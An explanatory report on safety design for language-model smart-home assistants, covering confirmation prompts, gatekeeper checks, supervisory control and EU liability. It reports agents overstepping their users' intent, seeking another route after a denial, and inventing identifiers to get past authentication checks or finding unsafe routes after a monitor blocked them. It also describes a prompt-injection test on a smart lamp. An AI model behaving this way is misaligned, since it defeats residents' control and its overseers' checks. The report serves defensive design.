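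The system also uses the state of the devices to avoid unnecessary questions. If a bedroom has two lamps and one is already on, "turn on the lamp" must mean the other, so the system acts without asking. If both are off, it asks which one. This depends on the hub's record being accurate. If the hub wrongly records a lamp as on, the system may switch on the wrong one without asking.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on instructions from the set by Li and colleagues. They compared it with the same model given four worked examples and the full description of the home:

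| Type of request | Model alone | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Possible command for one device | 67.0% | 50.4% |
| Impossible command for one device | 14.1% | 87.0% |
| Possible and impossible commands mixed | 0.5% | 24.5% |
| All requests | 30.0% | 58.6% |

The method is much better at rejecting impossible commands but worse at carrying out simple possible ones. About half of the simplest valid commands fail, compared with a third before, which the paper describes as a slight loss. A resident is likely to ask for a lamp that exists far more often than for a dehumidifier that doesn't, so the method could fail more often in daily use despite its higher overall score.

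Most of the improvement seems to come from the second stage. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, the system rejected 83.3% of impossible single-device commands without the first stage and 88.7% with it. Adding the first stage nearly doubled the amount of text the model had to process.

The paper also reports that SAGE, the free-loop system, completed 1.77% of all the requests. That figure seems to be an error, because in the same table SAGE scored 48.6% on the possible single-device commands and 29.8% on the impossible ones.

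The test of when to ask the user used SAGE's own 50 tasks and GPT-4o-mini. On clear requests, the two-stage method acted correctly without asking a question 71% of the time, compared with 43% for SAGE. On unclear requests, both systems correctly chose to ask 75% of the time. The two-stage method therefore reduced unnecessary questions but was no better at detecting when a question was necessary.

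The system rejects a command only if the room, device or function doesn't exist. It doesn't reject commands for being dangerous or because nobody asked for them, so the film character's "open the garage" would pass all three checks in any house with a motorised garage door.

### What does a yes cover?

Even when a resident has clearly asked for something, the system may do more than they meant. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is about to travel for a week and asks an agent to turn off devices at home to save as much energy as possible. The agent finds a refrigerator, a front-door security camera, a living-room light and a thermostat, and switches off all four. The food would spoil, and the camera wouldn't record a burglar.

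Taken literally, the request covers the refrigerator, which is a device that uses energy. But the traveller probably meant "save energy without spoiling my food or leaving the house unprotected", and a friend looking after the house would understand this. The agent had permission to control each of the four devices, so a permission check wouldn't have stopped it. Programmers describe the same problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where agents did more than people had asked while staying within their permissions.

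The confirmation question has to name the refrigerator and the likely result, such as "Turn off the refrigerator? The food in it will spoil." If the agent had asked only "Shall I turn off your devices to save energy?", the traveller would have said yes, still not thinking of the refrigerator. IoTGPT's single review would at least list the command to turn it off, but the traveller would have to notice one line among several.

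Yuan and colleagues label such cases by a strict rule that the agent should ask for confirmation before a risky action even when the user has specified it. This can annoy someone who has emptied the refrigerator and asks the system to turn it off, but people rarely request this, so one extra question is a small inconvenience.

The rule requires the system to recognise risky actions. Yuan and colleagues had 11 models read records of what agents had done, including this one, and judge whether the actions were safe. On records without an attacker, GPT-4o recognised 72% of the unsafe cases, and most of the other models did no better overall than guessing. Newer models may do much better, and only 30 of the 569 records concerned connected devices. A home doesn't have to depend on this ability, because its owner or the device's maker can mark the refrigerator and the camera in advance as devices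 the system must ask about before using.

### An approval that lasts for months

A resident who approves a trigger-action rule gives standing approval for every action it triggers. If the rule lowers the heating every night, the system will do so about 180 times in six months without asking her again. She may have forgotten her approval by the time a baby or an elderly parent moves in.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The review found that people often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated decisions they can't inspect, and that permissions people set in advance may not fit later situations.

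Requiring a new confirmation for every action, as the customer-service system does, would solve this but make the heating rule useless, because the resident set it up so that she wouldn't have to think about the heating each night. A permission with a time limit is less demanding. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) describes HearthNet, a system in which an agent can act only while it holds a temporary authorisation. The system rejects commands that arrive after the authorisation expires.

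The system could also ask again when something relevant changes, such as a new person in the household or a new device in the room, since a baby may arrive a week after the resident renews the rule. If the rule lowers the heating and someone creates a room named "nursery", the system could ask, "This rule also cools the nursery. Keep it?"

How soon a system should ask again also depends on what the resident approved. Some rules store an exact command, such as setting the thermostat to 17°C at eleven. Others, like SAGE's rule for the lights, store a sentence that a model interprets each time, so the model may choose different lights next month even though the resident approved the same sentence. A system could reasonably run a rule with an exact command for much longer before asking again.

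### Approving by habit

Each new question also makes people less likely to read the next one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older computer security research, which found that few people pay attention to or understand permission screens when they install software. People also tend to accept a consent request automatically if it resembles ones they have seen before.

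The same thing happens with language-model agents. Of the 16 users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this option reduces tiredness but quietly widens what the agent may do.

The largest measurement of how people answer permission prompts comes from programming. Users of Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for a study of 1,053 testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.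 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they owned, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline during a session is harder to explain by the practice environment, which stayed the same throughout.

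People in a home would probably answer fewer prompts than programmers do, which should help them stay attentive. But they may be cooking, carrying a child or half asleep when a smart speaker asks "Shall I go ahead?" A spoken question is easy to answer without thinking, and they can't reread it.

Questions about a whole plan may get more attention than questions about single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to write the software rather than safety. Still, a household might learn more from one question that lists everything the bedtime routine will do than from six questions about separate devices.

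The answers a system offers also affect what people approve. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants chose a limited permission 3.5 times as often with a tool designed to offer one. A home assistant could offer "just this once", "tonight" and "whenever I'm at home" instead of "always".

### A scale from acting to refusing

Users have limited attention, so a system should ask for confirmation only when the action warrants it. *AgenticOS* (2026) recommends that agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically and get explicit confirmation for high-risk or irreversible ones. It also recommends recording who confirmed an action and what the confirmation covered. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* proposes a similar order for homes, starting with ordinary questions and routine control of lights and air conditioning, followed by camera analysis,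 door locks and high-risk alerts. Actions need stronger confirmation the more directly they affect physical safety or privacy.

How sure the system should be before acting without asking varies widely, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, H the harm of taking it if they don't, and C the nuisance of a question. Acting without asking causes an average harm of (1 − p)H, so a question is worthwhile when (1 − p)H > C, assuming the person answers correctly. If wrongly turning on a lamp is twice as bad as an unnecessary question, the system should ask only when p is below 50%, but if wrongly opening the garage is a thousand times as bad, it should ask whenever p is below 99.9%.

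People don't always answer correctly, however. If a resident caught only 13.6% of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a question would prevent only about a seventh of the harm. For the most dangerous actions, the system should therefore refuse the request and leave the person to use the device's own controls. This suggests four responses:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
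| Act | Easy to undo and unlikely to hurt anyone | Turning on a reading lamp |
| Act and report | Easy to undo, but a mistake could go unnoticed | Lowering the heating after everyone has left |
| Confirm | Hard to undo or possibly harmful, but often useful | Unlocking the front door, or turning off the refrigerator |
| Refuse | Possibly severe harm that a quick yes is unlikely to prevent | Starting an oven when nobody is home |

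The categories apply to actions in particular circumstances, not to devices. Turning off a bedroom heater is harmless in May but can be dangerous in January if the person in bed is ill. The source of the request matters too. If a resident says "turn off the hall light" to the speaker, the system doesn't need to ask for confirmation, but if the same words come from an email the assistant is summarising, the system shouldn't act on them at all.

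When a resident refuses an action, the system should also rule out other ways of achieving the same result until she makes a new request. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies them permission. For example, if she refuses to let an agent unlock the front door for a delivery, the agent might propose opening the garage instead.

Emergency alerts are hard to place on this scale. The system has good reason to ask before calling an ambulance, because it could mistake someone doing yoga for someone who has fallen. But a person who has fallen may be unable to answer. If the system asks whether someone on the floor needs help and gets no reply within a short time, such as 30 seconds, it should call for help, whereas if nobody replies when it asks whether to unlock a door, it should leave the door locked.

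## What can be guaranteed by checks outside the model?

A rule such as "leave the door locked if nobody replies" is dependable only if ordinary code enforces it. Engineers use the term "gatekeeper" for code that accepts or rejects each command a model proposes. How much a gatekeeper can guarantee depends on what it checks, and developers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength.

### Five claims about one request

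Suppose a resident asks for a warm bedroom until ten o'clock. The model proposes two commands for a portable heater: turn on now at 21°C, and turn off at ten. The system's developer could make five claims about this plan, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | For the heater | What could support it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command is well formed | The home has this heater, and 21°C is one of its settings | A comparison with a list of devices and values | The list is correct |
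| The device accepts the command in its present state | The heater is online and has no fault | A check of the current state, or a trial run | Nothing changes between the check and the command |
| The command breaks no invariant | The heater never runs in an empty home | A state machine or logical check that covers every command | The rules are complete, the sensors are right and no command bypasses the check |
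| The system eventually completes the task | The heater turns on, and turns off at ten | Retries, time limits and a proof that the process can always finish | Devices and connections recover from faults |
| The physical result occurs | The bedroom reaches 21°C | A thermometer, read afterwards | The thermometer is accurate and the heater is powerful enough |

Keeping an invariant can conflict with completing a task. A gatekeeper that rejects every heater command never lets the heater run in an empty home, but it also stops the agent from warming the bedroom. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that programs that monitor an agent while it works give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. It also reports that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure the agent finishes the task safely. In one set of tests, models invented user identifiers to get past authentication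 checks, or found another unsafe route after the monitor had blocked the first.

No check made before the action can establish the physical result, which takes feedback from the room.

### Hewitt's gatekeeper

Hewitt (2026), in *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, built a voice assistant that runs entirely on a computer in the home. A speech recogniser turns the command into text, and a language model, Qwen2.5, writes the proposed device settings with a short explanation. The gatekeeper then compares the settings with a file that describes the home. For each proposed change, it checks five things:

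1. Is the device in the home?
2. Does the device have this attribute, such as brightness?
3. If the attribute has fixed options, is the value one of them?
4. If the value is a number, is it within the permitted range?
5. Does the number fit the permitted steps?

In the test home, the heating accepted temperatures from 14 to 35°C in half-degree steps. The gatekeeper can also pass one part of a command and block another. When the model invented a "pause" attribute for a smart speaker, only that part of the command was invalid. The gatekeeper accepts any text for values that no list could cover, such as the name of a film.

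Hewitt played 390 recorded commands through a laptop's speakers to a microphone 40 centimetres away. Many had a television, music or household activity in the background. With the larger of two versions of the model, the gatekeeper intervened on 35 commands. Sixteen contained an option the device didn't have, 12 an invented attribute, five a number out of range and two an invented device. One speaker had asked for the air conditioning to be set to 95, and the gatekeeper blocked the change because the maximum was 35.

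After these interventions, 82% of the 390 commands had the expected outcome and about 70 didn't. The gatekeeper can't catch a misheard word, a valid command for the wrong lamp, or a model that does nothing when it should act. The test also couldn't reveal a bad rule, because Hewitt produced the expected outcomes by applying the gatekeeper's own rules to the reference answers. It used small LEDs in place of appliances, so it didn't test whether real devices would reject commands.

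The gatekeeper can guarantee only that a command is well formed. Hewitt's thesis describes it as a guarantee that no unsafe command will reach a device, which would be true only if every value in the file were safe at all times. The front-door lock has two options, "locked" and "unlocked", so every unlock command passes, whoever gives it and at whatever hour. In an earlier test without the gatekeeper, the model's reply included the phrase "enabled security measures to guard the home", but its settings left the garage unlocked, and the gatekeeper would have passed them too. Hewitt leaves rules about combinations of devices and about who may control them to future work.

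*Device Context Protocol* (2026) describes a similar check of types and ranges for small devices, and encourages a trial run before an irreversible action such as unlocking a door. Its developers gave five language models control of a smart lamp and tried to mislead them with injected instructions. In 153 of the 160 resulting calls, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and in the other seven it obeyed the instructions and restarted the lamp. Restarting is a valid command for the lamp, so a check of types and ranges would not block it.

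### AutoIoT: searching for conflicts between rules

A single command can be valid and still work against another. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoIoT*, describe a system that writes trigger-action rules with a language model and then searches for conflicts between them. It looks for four types:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Two rules give one device incompatible states | Turn the desk lamp off when nothing moves, and on at 20:00 |
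| Two rules have opposite effects on the room | Turn on the heater below 5°C, and open the windows above 80% humidity |
| One rule's result triggers another rule | Motion turns on the light, and the light turns off the speaker |
| One rule changes the room and so triggers another | Cool the room to 24°C when it is hot, and turn on the heater below 25°C |

The owner uploads photographs or screenshots of the devices, their manuals and any preferences. The system uses these to list the devices with their possible states and actions, and the language model writes the rules. AutoIoT then turns the rules into a mathematical model that software can search. It does this in Maude, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps that change them.

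When Cheng and colleagues had language models write Maude code directly, the code was full of syntax errors. They therefore gave the model a template with three simple functions, which describe a device, a change of state and the starting state. The language model fills in the template, and ordinary code translates it into Maude. Maude then searches the states the home can reach from the starting state. If it finds a conflict, the language model receives the details and rewrites the rules. The researchers do not describe a second search to check the rewritten rules.

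In a test of AutoIoT with ten Xiaomi devices, the model wrote ten rules, and Maude found no conflicts. However, one rule turns off the desk lamp when the bedroom sensor detects nobody, and another makes the same lamp brighter when the door sensor is triggered. If someone came through the door while the bedroom was empty, the rules would give the lamp conflicting commands. This looks very much like the paper's example of the first type of conflict. Maude can search only what the template contains, so the language model's description of the home probably left something out.

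Cheng and colleagues found that writing the code for the search took 20 to 42 seconds, while the search itself took milliseconds. They didn't plant known conflicts and count how many the system found, so its accuracy is unknown.

A set of rules can also be free of conflicts and still be poor. Two of the ten rules turn on a ceiling light when the room is too warm or the air too dry, which fixes neither problem. AutoIoT compares rules with one another, so it would accept a single rule that runs a heater in an empty home.

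### A state machine that controls a heater

A designer can write the invariant "the heater is off when nobody is home" into a finite-state machine and have ordinary code enforce it. LLMind's state machine, by contrast, was only an outline for a script.

The simplest machine for the heater has four states, because the heater is on or off and the home is occupied or empty. Every state is safe except the one where the heater is on and the home is empty. Let S be the set of safe states. In state q, the gatekeeper permits command c only if the next state, δ(q, c), is in S. It therefore permits "turn on" when someone is home and blocks it when the home is empty.

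But the resident may turn on the heater and then leave. No new command reaches the gatekeeper, and the heater is now running in an empty home. This violates the invariant even though each command led to a safe state.

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for problems of this kind. In their theory, a supervisor is a program that restricts the system. It can prevent controllable events, such as a command to turn on the heater, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a person leaving or a sensor failing.

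The designer works backwards from the forbidden states. Let B₀ contain only the state "on, empty". At each round, the designer adds every state from which an uncontrollable event leads into the set:

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∪ {q : δ(q, u) ∈ Bₙ for some uncontrollable event u}

The process stops when a round adds nothing. The supervisor then blocks every command that would lead into the final set.

| State | Uncontrollable event | Where it leads | Must the supervisor avoid this state? |
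|---|---|---|---|
| Off, occupied | Last person leaves | Off, empty | No |
| Off, empty | Someone returns | Off, occupied | No |
| On, occupied | Last person leaves | On, empty | Yes, because it is one event away from the forbidden state |
| On, empty | Someone returns | On, occupied | Yes, because it is the forbidden state |

Since anyone might leave at any time, the supervisor can never allow the heater to run. This is correct under the rule as written, so nobody can enforce that rule on a heater that people use.

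The controller could send "turn off" as soon as the last person leaves, but the message might not arrive, and a lost connection is another uncontrollable event. A better design relaxes the rule so that the heater may run for up to ten minutes after the home becomes empty. A timer built into the heater turns it off ten minutes after the last "keep running" command, which the supervisor permits only while someone is home. When the last person leaves, the commands stop and the heater turns off within ten minutes, even if the Wi-Fi has failed.

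*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that releases software. A release that had already started could go live after an emergency had frozen all releases, because the supervisor had no step left to block. The paper finds that a safe system needs a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the release has begun. Splitting the release into two phases provides that step, as "keep running" does for the heater.

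### When the sensor fails

*Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) explains in its summary of the theory that a supervisor bases its decisions on what it can observe. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the conditions under which a supervisor can hold a system to exactly the specified behaviour. The specification must be controllable, meaning that no uncontrollable event can lead out of it, and observable, meaning that the supervisor's observations distinguish the situations that require different decisions.

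If the presence sensor stops responding, the supervisor can treat the home as possibly empty and turn the heater off. But if the sensor sticks at "someone is home", its reading is the same whether or not the home is empty, so no supervisor that relies on this sensor alone can keep the heater on when someone is home and off when no one is.

A second limit inside the heater reduces the damage if the sensor fails. Suppose the heater also turns off after two hours in total and stays off until somebody presses its button. If the sensor responds at once, the heater turns off within ten minutes of the last person leaving. If the sensor takes five minutes to report an empty home, the heater may run for 15 minutes. If the sensor is stuck, the heater may run for up to two hours. Giving a household each guarantee with its assumption is more useful than calling the heater "safe".

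### Checking invariants in a running system

*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests proposed actions against the devices' current state. A language model turns a request such as "if the soil is dry, water the plants" into a logical formula and matches each part to a sensor or an action. Ordinary code then reads the sensors and tests whether the condition holds. For a rule with one action, the code next uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together.

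The solver receives the formula ψ, the safety constraints C, the sensor readings s and the proposed action t, and permits the action only if ψ ∧ C ∧ s ∧ t can be true. In the paper's example, one rule starts a conveyor belt when a robot arm holds an item, and another forbids starting it when there is an obstacle. If both conditions hold, the rules contradict each other and the belt doesn't start.

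In simulated homes, greenhouses and factories, the system carried out every required action. On a measure that also penalised extra and wrongly ordered calls, it scored 100% on every task but one, where it scored 92%. A model that called the devices directly scored only 13% on its worst task. However, C was empty in all these tests, so they show that the system follows requests accurately but don't test the safety constraints. The solver also doesn't check rules with several actions.

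In a home, the formula can also block actions that would reduce a danger. Suppose C requires the bedroom to stay below 30°C and the room has reached 31°C. The readings now contradict C whatever the proposed action is, so the solver blocks everything it checks, including turning off the heater. A home system would need to test the state after the action, or always permit actions that reduce the danger.

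Ashfaq and colleagues say their guarantee covers whether the system had permission to act, according to the sensor readings, but not the action's physical effect. The system reads the sensors once for each goal, so a reading can be out of date by the time the system sends a later command.

### Protection in the device itself

Some protections work without the hub, the network or the language model. A thermal cut-out is a switch inside a heater that cuts the power at a set temperature. If laundry falls on the heater and blocks the airflow, the temperature inside rises and the cut-out should turn the heater off, even though the hub has no rule about laundry. Many portable heaters also switch off if they tip over.

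If a lock has a manual release, such as a knob on the inside that lets a resident move the bolt by hand, the resident can get out during a fire whatever the software has done.

IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household electrical appliances, has requirements for remote operation. Broadly, the controls on the appliance must take priority over remote commands. Before an appliance can start remotely, someone must also switch it to its remote setting by hand and set how long it will run. The standard makes exceptions for appliances that can run unattended without creating a hazard.

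A smart plug can defeat the purpose of these requirements. If someone leaves an old heater switched on at its own dial and connects it to a smart plug, any command that turns on the plug also starts the heater. The heater's maker may have assumed that a person would be standing beside it when it started.

Device protection also covers only the faults that its designer expected. A thermal cut-out prevents a heater from overheating, but a heater that works normally can still make a small bedroom dangerously hot for a baby. To prevent this, the household needs a limit based on the room's temperature and a working thermometer.

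### Testing a home with simulated residents

Designers can look for unsafe states before anyone moves in, but residents do things designers don't expect. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) used language models to imitate residents. They simulated one room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier and a window, and used six years of records from a Massachusetts weather station for outdoor conditions. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model received the time, the readings and the state of the devices, and chose which to turn on or off. Software checked ten rules every minute, such as "the window is closed when everyone is away".

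Without simulated residents, the home broke four of the ten rules. Two required the temperature and humidity to stay within limits, and the other two required the heater to run when it was cold and the vent to run when it was humid. With any of the three language models as the resident, the home broke all ten rules more often. The rules on temperature, humidity and the closed window seemed the most likely to be broken. Violations also varied by season, so a one-week test could miss them. Without residents, the home broke rules mostly in cold months, while the simulated residents caused more violations in hot months, with another peak in January.

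It is less clear that the models behaved like people. The researchers didn't compare them with real residents, and all three models date from 2023. The prompt set a comfortable room as the goal and gave the correct thresholds for the heater, the vent and the humidifier, which few residents would have in mind. It also used 1 for "on" with most devices but 1 for "closed" with the window, so some of the open windows may come from a model mixing up the codes. One worked example given to the models also treated a room at 0°C as if it were at 16°C.

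These problems matter less if the aim is to find faults. An unsafe state that a model reaches by mistake is still one the home can reach, and a tired resident or a faulty agent might reach it too. But the percentages don't predict how often a real household would break the rules.

The ten rules also contain mistakes. As worded, rule 4 requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, which contradicts rule 6. Its formula correctly applies when the air is too dry. As worded, rule 9 turns off the heater only when the room is too warm and nobody is home, so a heater could keep running in a cool, empty home. Its formula turns off the heater if either condition is true. A gatekeeper would enforce whichever version somebody had programmed, including any mistakes in it.

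### Harm that passes every check

A rule can be missing as well as wrong. The heater's state machine has no rule for a curtain that touches the grille, because its designer thought only about empty homes.

Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. Suppose a 2,000-watt heater and a 2,500-watt tumble dryer share an extension lead rated for 13 amps, or about 3,000 watts at 230 volts. Either appliance can run safely alone, but together they overload the lead. A gatekeeper that checks one device at a time permits both commands, so the household depends on the fuse. To prevent the overload, the rule has to limit the total power on the lead, and the file that describes the home has to record which appliances share it, a detail few owners would think to enter.

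Commands can also bypass the gatekeeper. The maker's app may contact the heater directly, or someone may press its button. In supervisory control, the button press is an uncontrollable event, which means the supervisor can't block it. If the designer adds it to the four-state machine, even "off, occupied" can lead to "on, occupied". The backward calculation then marks all four states as unsafe, so no supervisor can enforce the original rule. A timer inside the heater still limits the running time, however the heater was started.

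Gu and Zhu make the same point about software agents. Their proof of safety holds for any sequence of proposals from the language model, even a sequence that an attacker controls. The proof applies to the running system only under four assumptions, which require that the mathematical model tracks the system faithfully and that no action or event bypasses the check.

### Do strict rules bring back the old rigidity?

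A gatekeeper with a fixed list of permitted values could frustrate residents as the fixed templates of older assistants did. In Hewitt's test, someone asked the assistant to lock a bay window. The model proposed "locked", but the file listed only "open" and "closed", so the gatekeeper blocked the command. The person probably wanted the window shut, and a human helper would have shut it.

Unlike the template, which restricted what people could say, the gatekeeper restricts what the devices can do. A resident can still say "it's dark in here" or "I'm freezing", and the model can work out which lamp or heater would help. A rejection can also go back to the model as an error message, so that it tries "closed" instead. Hewitt suggests this, as well as automatic corrections such as moving a number to the nearest permitted value. Such corrections need care, because the request for air conditioning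 at 95 would become 35°C, the hottest setting available.

Some evidence suggests that strict checks needn't block much ordinary use. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi and Vishnunandan (2026) tested a gate that rejects unsafe or defective instructions to robots and gives each accepted task a set of invariants, starting conditions and stopping conditions. On 230 test tasks, in simulations and with real robots, it accepted far fewer defective commands while accepting most harmless ones. This result may not carry over to homes, where routines may be less clearly defined than the tasks in a robot test.

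When a gatekeeper program refuses an agent's command, the agent often tries again, and each attempt takes another call to the model. Gu and Zhu prove that a gatekeeper that refuses only what safety requires can cause far more of these retries than a stricter one. Suppose a heater may not run while the window is open. A permissive gatekeeper lets the agent open the window and then refuses every attempt to start the heater. A stricter one keeps the window shut until the heating has finished, so the agent may never have a heater command refused.

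Somebody has to write strict rules and update them when the home changes, which is why Hewitt considers her system most suitable for small and medium-sized homes. Rules also block some sensible requests. A ban on heating an empty home, for example, stops a resident from warming it before she gets back. A household could apply the ban only to the portable heater, since central heating is designed to run unattended. If she then writes "I'm freezing, home in half an hour", the model can turn up the radiators.

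## Who answers for the damage when an action goes wrong?

Even with checks outside the model, some wrong actions will get through, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a resident in an EU country has an assistant, a hub and a smart lock from three different companies. At one in the morning she says, "make sure the front door isn't unlocked". The assistant misreads this and sends an unlock command, the hub passes it on, and the lock unlocks the door. An hour later a burglar walks in, takes her jewellery, smashes a cabinet and knocks her down, breaking her wrist.

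### Which law applies to the burglary

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules for compensation when a defective product causes damage. The resident has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that a company was careless. The directive counts software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted as a product.

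Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products placed on the market that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Which rules apply depends on when the product first reached the EU market, not on when the resident bought it or when the burglary happened. If the maker supplied the lock to a shop in November 2026, the 1985 rules apply even if the resident bought it the following spring. A software update can bring an older speaker under the new rules if it substantially modifies the product. To count as substantial, the update must change the speaker's performance or purpose in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also add or increase a hazard. Replacing a fixed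 list of voice commands with a language model that can open doors might qualify.

Even if all three products in the burglary case reached the market in 2027, the answers would have to come from the wording of the law, because no court can have applied the new rules to a home assistant yet. The directive cites no earlier judgment or official finding about an assistant that operated the wrong device.

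### Is a misread sentence a defect?

Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A court considers the expectations of the public at large, foreseeable use, and the effect of other products connected to it. The preamble gives a smart home system as an example of such a connection.

The resident can argue that people often speak to an assistant half asleep, that an unlock command at one in the morning is unusual, and that a confirmation or a PIN could have stopped it. The preamble also supports holding a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The assistant provider can reply that no assistant understands every sentence, and that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

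The resident seems to have the better argument. The public may accept an assistant that sometimes turns on the wrong lamp, but probably not one that opens the front door at night without asking. A court can take into account a warning like Google's, to use the controls only for convenience, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

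The companies might also blame the burglar, but the directive doesn't reduce their liability when a defect and a third party's act both contribute to the damage. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, but the rule isn't limited to hackers. The resident would still have to show that the unlocked door led to the burglary, which would be difficult if the burglar had climbed through a window.

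### Which losses count

The directive covers the broken wrist, including medical costs and lost income. It also covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, but not ordinary unease about sleeping in the house. The smashed cabinet counts as damaged property. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, so it doesn't cover the lock. It also excludes damage to the lock caused by a defective assistant if the lock's maker controlled the link between them.

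Liability for the stolen jewellery is less clear, because the directive covers "damage to, or destruction of" property and doesn't mention theft. A stolen ring may be undamaged. A court could treat permanent loss as equivalent to destruction, but the companies have a serious argument from the wording against paying for what is often the largest loss in a burglary.

If the burglar had also taken a laptop, the family photographs on it might count as destroyed data, unless the resident could restore them for free from a backup. A higher insurance premium is a purely economic loss, which doesn't by itself create liability under the directive. Nor does the invasion of her privacy, although other laws may cover it.

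### What each party might owe

| Party | Possible responsibility | Evidence it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Her compensation may fall if her own fault contributed | Her account of what she said, the settings, phone notifications, and the history on a hub she runs herself |
| Assistant provider | Compensation, if its software was defective | The recording or transcript, the model version, the command and any confirmation |
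| Hub maker | Compensation, if the hub altered the command or lacked a check that people could expect | The time, the command and the account or program that sent it |
| Lock maker | Compensation, if the lock was defective or the assistant counts as part of it | The command received, the credentials and the movement of the bolt |

The resident's own conduct matters most if she ignored a way to prevent the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. Turning off the PIN after a clear warning could have the same effect. If the burglar also took a flatmate's bicycle, the directive wouldn't make the resident liable for it, because she only used the products. The flatmate would have to rely on national law, which generally requires proof that the resident was careless.

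The assistant provider faces the greatest risk of liability, because its software turned a request to keep the door locked into an unlock command. The hub maker has a better defence if its product passed on a valid command correctly. Hub software can also fall outside the directive if it is free and open-source and its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. But a company that sells a device containing that software can be liable for a defect in the software even though the developers aren't.

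The lock maker's liability depends on its relationship with the assistant provider. The preamble lists a voice assistant that controls products as an example of a "related service", which can count as a component of the lock. It counts only if the lock maker supplied, authorised or consented to the link between the lock and the assistant. Presenting the assistant as part of the lock is enough, but merely making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not. A badge on the box that names the assistant may or may not be enough.

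If two companies are liable for the same damage, the resident can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. She has three years to claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

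### Getting the records

The logs could show where the mistake happened. If the transcript reads "isn't unlocked" and the command reads "unlock", the assistant misinterpreted the transcript. If the transcript is wrong, the speech recogniser made the error. If the assistant sent "lock" and the lock received "unlock", the fault is between the two, probably in the hub or the maker's cloud service.

The resident doesn't need all of this before she sues. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the police report and a notification that the door unlocked at 01:04, a court can order a company to disclose its relevant evidence. The court must presume that the company's product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. A lock that opened after a clear command to "lock the door" might count as an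 obvious malfunction more easily than an assistant that was confused by "isn't unlocked".

If the evidence is too technical for her to prove the defect even after disclosure, she may only have to show that a defect is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the language model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company still has. If the provider deleted the recording the next morning under its normal privacy settings, there may be nothing left to disclose, and the directive doesn't generally require companies to keep such recordings. The resident should therefore save the hub's history and request her data quickly. EU data protection law lets her request personal data such as her voice recordings. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also gives users access to data from their connected products,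 but neither law helps if the command was never recorded.

### Locks and assistants under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) mainly covers security against attackers. It requires makers of connected products to protect them from unauthorised access and to deal with weaknesses found later. Its list of "important" products includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarm systems. The European Parliament says in its summary that such products face stricter assessment because a failure could harm users' health, security or safety.

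Smart home assistants and locks are in the lower of two classes of important products that face stricter assessment. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101*, products in this class need a third-party assessment only if they don't meet the harmonised standards or lack a suitable European certificate.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. A lock that reaches the market before then doesn't have to meet the design requirements unless its maker later modifies it substantially.

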